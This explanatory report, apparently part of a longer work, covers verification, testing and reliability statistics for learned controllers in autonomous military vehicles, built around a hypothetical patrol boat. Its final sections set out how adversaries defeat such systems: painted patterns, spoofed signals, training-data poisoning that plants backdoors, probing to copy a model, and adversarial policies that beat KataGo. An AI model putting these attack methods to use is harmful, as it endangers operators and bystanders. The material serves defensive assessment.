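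Each steering correction halves the earlier error, but errors in position can build up. If the tool's range of speeds is too wide by 0.1 metres per second at each end, its range of positions will be 60 metres too wide at each end after ten minutes.

Turning adds another error. Suppose a buoy's position relative to the boat's bow is known to within a square 10 metres across. If the boat turns 45 degrees, that square is tilted relative to the bow, and the smallest upright square around it is about 14 metres across. If a tool draws a new upright square around the last one after each turn, the square is about 320 metres across after ten such turns, even though the actual uncertainty about the buoy's position has not grown.

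Designers can avoid the long chain by proving that one step never leaves a chosen set. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use this approach to define safety for a car's automatic emergency brake. If S is the set of safe states and EB is the effect of braking, the condition is:

EB(S) ⊆ S

That is, braking from any safe state leads to another safe state. In the steering example, S could be all errors of up to 10 degrees. One step shrinks this range to ±5.5 degrees, which is inside ±10, so the same argument applies to every later step. If the model is right, the boat's error never exceeds 10 degrees.

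Finding a suitable S for a more complicated vehicle is the hard part. The 2026 competition included 12 questions of this kind about standard control tasks, and three tools settled them all, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. In the drone benchmark, tools had to check whether the controller always brings a small quadrotor closer to a stable state. α,β-CROWN proved this for 68 of the 80 regions and found failures in the other 12.

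These problems are small, though, with at most six quantities and at most about 4,000 parameters. The patrol boat's two position coordinates, heading and speed make four quantities, and tracking two ferries in the same way brings the total to 12.

### Cameras

The set of inputs is easy to write down for a network that receives a speed and a distance, but not for one that receives camera images, because nobody has a formula that defines, for example, every picture of a harbour with a swimmer in it.

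One substitute is to start from a real scene and allow small changes. A competition benchmark for indoor robots does this by moving the camera slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved that the network's label stays the same in 93 of the 100 cases, but a boat's camera moves much further than that with every wave.

One way to simplify verification is to put a second network, called a generator, in front of the controller to produce its input images. In the aircraft taxiing benchmark, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Verification tools therefore consider only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's questions in 2026, and 59 of the answers were proofs that the controller stays close to a simpler model of itself.

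Those proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce afternoon shadows, the controller could still fail when they appear. This is a realistic worry because the Collins taxiing network described earlier was trained only on morning images.

That network came from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, in which Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. One of their goals was to find new ways to formally verify learned components, but the phase 1 demonstration, on a Boeing taxiing system, relied on a run-time monitor.

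Formal proof has made more progress on aerospace networks that don't use camera images. Collins also contributed a competition benchmark of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. These networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and use measurements from sensors on the part. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 claims, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. A bad estimate could still lead to a missed repair, but maintenance advice is easier to double-check than a steering command.

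The US military continues to fund this research. The organisers of the 2026 competition acknowledged support from the Air Force Research Laboratory and from another DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning.

Sensors can give false readings even when the input is a single number. Rueß and Burton give the example of a manhole cover that produces a false radar reflection. If the patrol boat's radar reads 300 metres when a ferry is 150 metres away, a proof about how the network handles a reading of 300 does not show that the boat will respond safely to the ferry.

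### When the model or the arithmetic is wrong

A closed-loop proof depends on a model of the vehicle. If compass readings arrive immediately, it is easy to prove that the boat with K = 1 removes its whole heading error in one second. But with a one-second delay, the real boat zigzags forever, as the earlier calculation showed. The drone benchmark has a similar weakness, because its model of the quadrotor's motion is a small trained network. The proofs apply to this approximation, and to cover a real drone they would need to allow for how far its motion differs from the model's.

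Designers can build in that allowance. Suppose wind and waves can push the patrol boat off course by up to w degrees each second. Starting from an error of up to 10 degrees, the error a second later is at most:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 + w = 5.5 + w

The boat stays within 10 degrees as long as each push, w, is no more than 4.5 degrees. If rough weather produces pushes of 6 degrees, the proof no longer applies. Allowing for larger pushes covers more weather but makes the property harder to prove, and eventually false. To handle conditions the proof doesn't cover, the designers can narrow the operating envelope or use a monitor.

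Computer arithmetic is another source of error. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds the sum back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

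Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the 2025 competition twice, once with strict checking and once allowing an error of a millionth in the counterexamples. Under strict checking, NNV was credited with proving 190 of the 200 properties for photographs in 100 classes. With the allowance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong.

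For 2026, the organisers changed the rules so that a borderline counterexample could earn points without making an opposing proof count as wrong. Two tools can now earn full marks for contradictory answers. This seems to have happened at least once, on a benchmark for a car's cruise control. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 questions and found 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 17, so α,β-CROWN must have proved at least one property that Vibecheck disproved. Neither tool received a penalty.

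Reluplex had a related weakness. It checked its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but Katz and colleagues accepted that this didn't guarantee a correct answer. A practical remedy is to leave a safety margin. If the boat can tolerate an output of 1.5, the designers can try to prove that the output never exceeds 1.4, which makes a rounding error of a millionth irrelevant. They should also run their tests on the computer the boat will use at sea.

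### Proving the wrong property

One of the ACAS Xu properties failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. It required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. However, the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. If an aircraft has just been told to turn, the network may advise it to keep turning even though the danger is distant. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable.

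Their explanation is plausible, but developers who have just seen 35 networks fail have an obvious reason to conclude that the requirement was wrong. An independent reviewer, preferably a pilot, would be useful at that point.

When a property fails, people investigate. A wrong property that holds is more dangerous, because the tool reports success and people stop checking. For example, a proof that a patrol boat always slows down for other vessels does not show that it will slow down for swimmers, if its requirements left them out.

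## Testing across cases and counting what the tests show

A test runs the boat itself, so it can expose a problem that nobody wrote a property about. If the patrol boat nearly hits a swimmer during a trial, the crew will object even if no requirement mentions swimmers. But each test covers only one case, so engineers need ways to choose cases and to work out how much they can conclude from a run of successes.

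### From simulation to exercises

Test teams usually start where mistakes have minor consequences and add real equipment in stages. *Autonomy for the World*, a case study from Shield AI, an American company that writes software for flying military aircraft, describes three stages: simulation, tests with the aircraft's real hardware, and supervised flight. Armed forces then test the system in exercises alongside other units.

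| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal on the patrol boat | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The controller's software | Bad decisions in thousands of encounters | Whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | The onboard computer and its connections too | Late readings and lost messages | Glare, or weed around the propeller |
| Sea trial with a safety crew | The whole boat and the water | Handling that differs from the simulation | Rare events |
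| Exercise | Other units, operators and radio traffic too | Muddle between the operator, the boat and everyone else | Whatever a real enemy would do differently |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the boat's own computer to simulated sensors and a simulated engine. This is a good way to find timing faults. A desktop simulation might deliver every compass reading instantly when the real wiring takes a second, and that delay is enough to make the boat zigzag forever under the steering rule with K = 1.

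Failures can also arise between parts that each work correctly, as reportedly happened when the US Navy's drone boats collided off California. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for these failures in simulation. Each supplier provides a model of its part as a sealed program, and a coordinating program passes values between the models at set times. Engineers can then run the steering, engine and navigation together without any supplier revealing its design.

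### Choosing the cases

Suppose ten factors affect how well the boat does its job, such as wave height, visibility, the angle of the sun and the number of ferries. If the engineers pick four settings for each, the number of combinations is:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

At ten minutes each, one boat would need about 20 years to run them all without a break.

Pairwise testing, a common shortcut, requires only that every setting of each factor appear at least once with every setting of each other factor. Ten factors with four settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so a plan needs at least 16 tests, and a few dozen are enough.

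Testing every pair of settings works well for a fault that depends on two conditions, such as a camera missing white hulls when the sun is low. It is much less reliable if the fault also needs a wet lens. With ten factors of four settings each, there are 120 ways to choose three factors and 64 combinations of settings for each choice, or 7,680 combinations in total. Each test covers 120 of them, one for each choice of three factors, so 30 tests cover at most 3,600, which is less than half.

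Tests can also miss failures that occur between the chosen settings. Engineers who test waves of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres may never learn that the boat loses track of dinghies at 1.2 metres. Latin hypercube sampling, one of the alternatives that Sitorus and colleagues list, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are tests and uses each slice once, so 30 tests include 30 different wave heights. Neither method handles timing well, though. A ferry's turn may be harmless 40 seconds into an encounter but dangerous at 45 seconds, and a long encounter contains far too many such choices to list.

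Another approach is to train a neural network to pick out difficult cases for simulation. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (2021) did this for a ship's collision-avoidance controller, itself a network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers scored each simulation by the risk of collision and compliance with the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Most of the selected scenarios were challenging. Such a selector saves computing time, but it may miss failures that are very different from those it learned from.

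### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing sets a second program, the adversary, against the system under test. The adversary controls things the system can't, such as the wind and the other ships, and learns by reinforcement learning how to cause a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, gave it three kinds of reward:

At each step: the logarithm of the probability of whatever the adversary just did

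At the end, if the system failed: a fixed bonus

At the end, if it didn't: minus the distance by which the failure was missed

The adversary uses the miss distance to guide its search. If a ferry misses the patrol boat by 40 metres in one run and by 10 in the next, the adversary can learn from the closer miss even though neither run ended in a collision.

The step-by-step reward steers it towards failures that might really happen. A ferry can nearly always hit the boat by swerving at the last second, but knowing this doesn't help the designers much. Suppose such a swerve has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the ferry can also hit the boat by making three ordinary course changes, each with a probability of 1 in 10:

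One swerve: ln(1/10,000) = −9.2

Three ordinary changes: 3 × ln(1/10) = −6.9

The ordinary changes score higher because together they are ten times as likely, so the adversary will prefer them.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system for crewed aircraft from the same family as ACAS Xu. They started from 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. Several of the near-collisions happened because the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to react to the first advice, so one began its climb from underneath the other.

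With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some, all three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate, so they closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The team also built a version for comparing two systems. It runs both through matching encounters and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 encounters, it found ten in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was replacing, did not. With the roles reversed, it found 22 in which only TCAS failed. After a software update, engineers can use this method to look directly for cases that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

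The adversary was designed to cause failures, so its find rate of 18 in 100 is not the system's failure rate. To estimate the failure rate, engineers have to draw encounters at random from a realistic model. When they did this for nearly 6 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700 and TCAS in about 1 in 4,600. A search that finds no failures is inconclusive, because it may have missed some. The results of a search also depend on the simulator. In this study, the simulated pilots always obeyed the advice after a fixed delay, which real pilots don't.

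*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It used a deep neural network as the adversary, which found failures that were more likely to occur and needed less computation. Sitorus and colleagues have now applied the method to ships. Their adversary sets waypoints for several ships at once and loses points for abrupt turns, which keeps the traffic plausible. It can observe only part of the simulation, so the team gave it a memory of earlier observations.

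The adversary learned to cause collisions across different traffic layouts, and the team could also make it work against another version of the collision-avoidance system. A navy that updates its boats every month could reuse such an adversary instead of starting a new search each time. However, the team already knew that the ship's main weakness was dealing with threats one at a time, so the experiment is better evidence that the search can exploit a weakness than that it can discover one.

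### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its flight system can imitate other aircraft and has a separate space from which AI software can send commands. DARPA used the jet to move its Air Combat Evolution programme from simulation, in the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, to real flight.

The AI pilots, or agents, learned to fight in simulation. Shield AI, which had bought the AlphaDogfight winner Heron Systems, ran millions of simulated dogfights a day and matched its best agents against increasingly strong opponents. The company expected an agent to win more than 90% of the fights it started from an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. It also checked how smoothly the agent flew.

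Agents first flew the real jet in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how four teams flew different agents, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft first, but skipped this and saved a year or more. The Air Force was also testing agents for longer-range combat on the same jet, and the two programmes made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, according to The Aviationist (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could swap one set of algorithms for another in minutes.

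By September 2023, the dogfighting programme had made 21 test flights over three periods. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across those flights. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that engineers were reprogramming the agents almost daily.

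DARPA said after the first flights that it had found no major issues, but some differences from simulation. Shield AI gives the example of an agent that test pilots found too aggressive when it closed in to use its gun, which made live engagements difficult. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the other aircraft. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and Shield AI reported an immediate improvement in precision and safety.

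The team had caught another problem before flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. An agent could have won by pulling a turn that would break a real jet. This gap is like the missing 500-foot rule in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and running more fights in the same simulator would not have exposed it.

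In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then attacking ones, and finally nose-to-nose engagements in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that speed is their closing speed, which seems likely, they were just over a second apart.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the run-up to the dogfights. They switched between agents to compare them, and either the pilots or the jet's automatic "safety trips" could stop an agent that was about to leave the permitted flight conditions or hit something. Shield AI lists descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft among the conditions for breaking off a fight. The pilots never had to take control from an agent during the run-up and never used the safety switch in the dogfights. The team also reported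 no violations of its training rules.

This is good evidence that a learned controller can fly close to another jet without an accident when several layers of protection surround it. It is much weaker evidence about combat. DARPA classified the results of the fights, so nobody outside can tell how often the agents won. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A's work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. (Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the jet on 2 May 2024, according to Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. That may have done more for confidence inside the Air Force than any statistic.)

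Some of those gaps are narrowing. The Air Force has ordered a radar for the jet, and in February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its own agent had practised evading missiles in more than 100 separate planned trials, known as test points. Engineers changed the agent within hours of feedback from the test pilots. They also tried out software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. If the software works, it could help show when simulated results can be relied on as evidence of how an agent will fly.

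### Emerald Flag

The Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft have reached the exercise stage. During 2026 they carried inert missiles, then fired live ones. They also flew in formation for the first time, using Shield AI's software to practise long-range combat tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

At the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). These jets have nobody on board to press a safety switch, although crewed aircraft probably escorted them.

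The exercise is the drones' first large one alongside crewed fighters, and the first live attempt to run the whole chain from an order to its result. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, said in September that it would be small. He wanted to learn, among other things, whether the radio works properly and whether the "target" button does what it should. These basic checks matter because an agent that flies perfectly is no use if the pilot's order doesn't reach it.

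As of early December, the Air Force had published no results. DefenseScoop reported that the service would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes before the exercise and will release only limited details afterwards. This secrecy has obvious security reasons, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the results with goals set in advance. A trouble-free exercise would be welcome after a YFQ-42A crashed earlier in the programme, but four aircraft in one exercise could show very little about how often such a jet will fail.

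### What a clean record shows

Suppose the patrol boat fails on a fraction p of its missions, and each mission's result is independent of the others. The chance of n missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, and statisticians treat such values of p as ruled out with 95% confidence. The highest value left is the solution of:

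(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Record without a failure | n | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol boat stops when engineers cut the radio link | 20 | 14% |
| X-62A test flights, with a safety pilot's takeover as the failure | 21 | 13% |
| Automatic pull-ups in the Auto GCAS tests | 1,670 | 0.18% |
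| Missions needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.1% |

The engineers' test of the radio link succeeded twenty times out of twenty, but the boat could still fail to stop about one time in seven. Running 2,995 missions would take about four years at two patrols a day. If the boat fails once during those missions, the engineers need about 4,740 missions to support the same claim.

Showing that a system usually performs well takes far less testing. Twenty-nine wins in a row are enough to show that an agent wins more than 90% of its fights. A co-founder of Shield AI told TWZ that the company's AI pilot wins 99.9% of engagements. Showing that in live flight would again take 2,995 fights without a loss, so the figure presumably comes from simulation.

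Testers can run far more missions in a simulator than in the real world, but the results only limit the failure rate inside the simulator. Three million simulated missions without a failure would rule out a rate above 1 in a million there. If the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that causes a failure on 1 real mission in 500, the boat's true failure rate is at least 1 in 500, no matter how many simulated missions it completes.

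Results from real missions can also mislead if the missions are too alike. Suppose the boat makes 3,000 patrols without a failure, 100 on each of 30 days, and each day's weather determines whether that day's patrols all succeed or all fail. The record amounts to only 30 independent tests, and the boat could still fail on nearly 10% of days. The same problem affects a hundred test points flown in a few sorties with one version of an agent.

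*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies what an assessor can claim when the tests might be correlated. It finds that seeing some failures can allow confidence to keep growing towards certainty. A likely reason is that a perfect record could come from repeating what is in effect the same test, whereas a failure among many successes shows that the results can differ.

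It also helps to record the type of each failure, because a log that contains only "error" loses some of the evidence. The patrol boat can miss a ship that is there or report one that isn't, and the harbourmaster cares more about the first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) works out separate confidence limits for assessors who know the type of each failure and for those who don't.

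### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation aims for catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. For a rate per hour, the same calculation gives:

3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours without a failure

One aircraft would need about 342,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

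Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that no practical amount of testing can establish a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. They also rejected two alternatives, one of which is to fix faults as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. A curve based on failures every few hundred hours would have to be extended far beyond the data to reach one failure per billion hours, and checking that it still holds there would take as long as testing for that rate directly.

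The other is redundancy. Suppose two separately written controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the boat fails only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, that happens in about one hour in 10 billion. But if the second controller also fails in just 1% of the hours when the first does, both fail in one hour in 10 million, a thousand times as often. The engineers would have to test the pair for billions of hours to show that the failures don't coincide, and redundancy was meant to avoid a test that long.

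Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered an assessor who starts with no real opinion about the failure rate and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the patrol boat has a 99% chance of completing its next 10 hours, but only a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 and 9% of completing another 10,000. A test therefore supports confident predictions only for periods much shorter than the test. To predict much further ahead, the assessor needs strong evidence from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any available evidence was strong enough to support a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

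A patrol boat doesn't need to be that reliable. If the harbourmaster would accept one boundary crossing in 100,000 hours, testing this directly would take 300,000 hours without a crossing, or 34 years for one boat. If the boat has a run-time monitor, the engineers can test the network and the monitor separately. About 300 hours of testing can show that the network heads for the boundary less than once in 100 hours, and 2,995 staged approaches can show that the monitor fails less than once in 1,000 approaches. Multiplying the two rates gives one crossing in 100,000 hours.

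This is feasible, but Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor works as well when the network goes wrong as it did in the staged approaches. It won't if both rely on the same faulty satellite receiver.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The 3/n rule uses only the trial results, but engineers may already know something about the boat from proofs, simulations and experience with similar boats. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and updates it with the test results.

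Few people could write down a complete prior that reflects what they actually believe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), co-authored by Strigini, suggests that an assessor could state only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" some value. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests.

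For the patrol boat, suppose the assessor is already confident, to some degree θ, that the boat fails on at most 1 mission in 10,000. The aim is 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts all of θ at exactly 1 in 10,000 and everything else just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean record is hardest to tell apart from success. After n clean missions, the odds that the boat is good enough are:

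θ/(1 − θ) × (0.9999/0.999)ⁿ

They need to reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean missions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 90% needs only about a quarter of the 2,995 missions. One who starts at 50% needs more than 2,995, because the method is cautious. The comparison is a little loose because "95% confidence" means different things in the two methods. In the Bayesian method it is the probability that the boat is good enough, while in the ordinary method it describes how unlikely the clean record would be if the boat weren't good enough.

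*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high confidence before testing could reduce the amount of testing autonomous vehicles need to a feasible level. This answers the objection for moderate failure rates. But the argument then depends on where the 90% came from, and a developer with a deadline has a strong incentive to accept that figure.

It also doesn't justify the claim of one failure in a billion hours. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 billion hours and wants to show that it is below one in a billion. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the guaranteed confidence rises only from 80% to 80.001%, so practically all of it still comes from the prior.

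For some simple software, an assessor can instead start from the belief that it may contain no faults. A short program that shuts down a reactor, for example, might be perfect, and a record with no failures strengthens that belief. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* rules out this starting belief for self-driving cars, because their learned parts are certain to be imperfect. The same is surely true of a network that detects dinghies in camera images.

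### After a change of software or harbour

All these counts apply only if the system tested is the one that goes to sea. If the engineers retrain the patrol boat's network after 2,000 clean missions, the new network has completed none. It may well be better, but retraining changes millions of weights at once, and learning to cope with glare can make a network worse in rain. The X-62A's engineers changed their agents almost daily, which was a sensible way to improve them but left no version with much of a test record. Even the 13% limit for those 21 flights is therefore too low, because it treats the flights as tests of a single system.

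The old version's record still has some value if the engineers have good reason to think that the new version is no worse. If they are 95% confident that the old version met its limit and 99% confident that the update did no harm, they can be at least 94% confident that the new version meets the limit too. After ten such updates, this minimum falls to 85%. If they are only 90% confident about each update, it falls to zero after ten. Statisticians have developed more careful versions of this argument, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) draws on their work about claims of improvement and evidence from earlier, similar systems.

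The Pentagon has recognised the problem, although its operational test office has since lost much of its staff. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a research report for that office, devotes one of its main parts to testing weapons that change over time. The work includes digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep updated to match a real machine. A good twin could quickly show whether an update has broken something, although the usual doubts about simulators apply.

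Even if the software stays the same, a record can also lose its value when the operational profile changes, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. Suppose the boat completes its 2,995 clean missions in a harbour with fog on 1% of days. About 30 of those missions took place in fog, so they rule out only failure rates in fog above roughly 10%. That limit hardly matters in the home harbour, because fog is so rare.

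Now the navy moves the boat to a port with fog on 30% of days. Failures in fog alone could cause 0.3 × 10% = 3% of its missions to fail without contradicting the perfect record. The claim weakens from 1 failure in 1,000 missions to about 1 in 33, even though the boat and its software are the same. To restore the original claim, the engineers need many more missions in fog, or a rule that keeps the boat in port on foggy days.

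## Testing against an enemy who chooses the cases

If the patrol boat moves to a foggier port, it will meet conditions it handles badly more often. An enemy can make sure it meets only those conditions.

Suppose one input in a million makes the boat's network label a vessel as open water. The chance that a million random tests all miss such inputs is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

If a system passes three million randomly chosen tests without a failure, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a million inputs make the system fail. That rarity doesn't protect the system once an enemy has found such an input, because the enemy can use it deliberately.

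An enemy may not need long to find a pattern that fools the network. If a hull has 20 panels, each either black or white, there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. If only one of them fools the network, an enemy who guesses needs about half a million tries on average. But if the enemy has a copy of the network, and the network's confidence score for "vessel" drops slightly each time a panel takes the right colour, the enemy can change one panel at a time, check the score, and work out the pattern in 21 tries. Real networks are harder to search because the panels' effects interact, but even a rough score makes the search much shorter.

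Adaptive stress testing also searches for failures, but it rewards its simulated adversary for finding likely ones. A real enemy has no reason to prefer likely failures, and may do things an ordinary ferry would not.

### Kinds of interference

| Kind | Example on the patrol boat | Why ordinary trials miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered appearance | A painted pattern makes a vessel look like open water to the network | No ordinary vessel carries the pattern |
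| False signals | A fake satellite position leads the boat away from the channel | The trials use genuine signals |
| Corrupted training data | The network ignores any vessel that flies a certain flag | The flag never appears in the trials |
| Exploiting a learned strategy | One vessel lures the boat away while another slips in | The other vessels in the trials aren't trying to win |

In an example from DARPA (2019), a car's software read a stop sign with an altered appearance as a 45 mph speed limit. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports a DARPA official's warning that a carefully designed sticker might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. A sticker has to work from different angles and in different light. An attacker who can alter the camera's data directly avoids that difficulty but must first break into the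 system.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marked eight points where an enemy could interfere with a typical battlefield system, from the scenes its builders photograph for training to the finished model in use. One form of interference is probing the model to extract information about it. Probing doesn't cause a failure by itself, but it could give an enemy a copy of the model, which makes failures much quicker to find.

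Corrupted training data is particularly hard to find by inspection. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda drawn up with the US National Science Foundation, warns that the same small number of manipulated files can plant a backdoor however large the training set is. Suppose an enemy plants 100 bad files and an inspector checks 10,000 files at random. If the set contains a million files, the inspector has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad file. If it contains a billion, the chance is 0.1%. A navy can guard its own harbour pictures, but its developers may start from a public model that somebody else trained on billions of files.

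The agenda also argues that military systems should keep learning in the field, because periodic retraining can be too slow. But the enemy could then feed them bad data throughout their deployment. Freezing the weights prevents this, but has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

The clearest evidence about learned strategies comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program against a fixed copy of it. The second program could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

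KataGo plays better when it searches further ahead before each move. The researchers measured this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures.

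KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A monitor that relied on the program's confidence would therefore have raised the alarm too late. The same could happen on the patrol boat if its backup took over only when the network's confidence was low.

The attacker did worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. However, one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. An enemy may therefore not need a copy of the exact system if a person can recognise the weakness and adapt the trick.

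KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. In one test of the retrained program, the old attacker won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each defended program.

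| Defence | New attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| More training on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, the program nearly always beat the earlier attackers, as long as it searched a little before each move. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence had made attacks trained with little computing power less effective against a program that searched deeply. But the attacker in the table, trained with 26% of the program's computing power, still won 42% of games.

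Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as retraining the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that if finding attacks took less computing power, developers could train against many more of them. They think a robust Go program may be possible, but that it would probably require significant design changes.

This matters for the dogfighting agents on the X-62A, which also learned by playing against other software. Winning 90% of fights against those opponents doesn't show how an agent would do against one trained specifically to beat it. Real enemies would have a harder job than the Go attackers, since they can't practise against the agent thousands of times unless they steal or copy it. The agents also met a range of opponents in training, which may help. Finding out how vulnerable they are would require training an attacker against them.

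### Randomised smoothing

Training a network against known attacks does not guarantee that it will resist new ones. Randomised smoothing guarantees resistance, but only to small changes to an image. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel, runs the network on each copy and uses the most common label.

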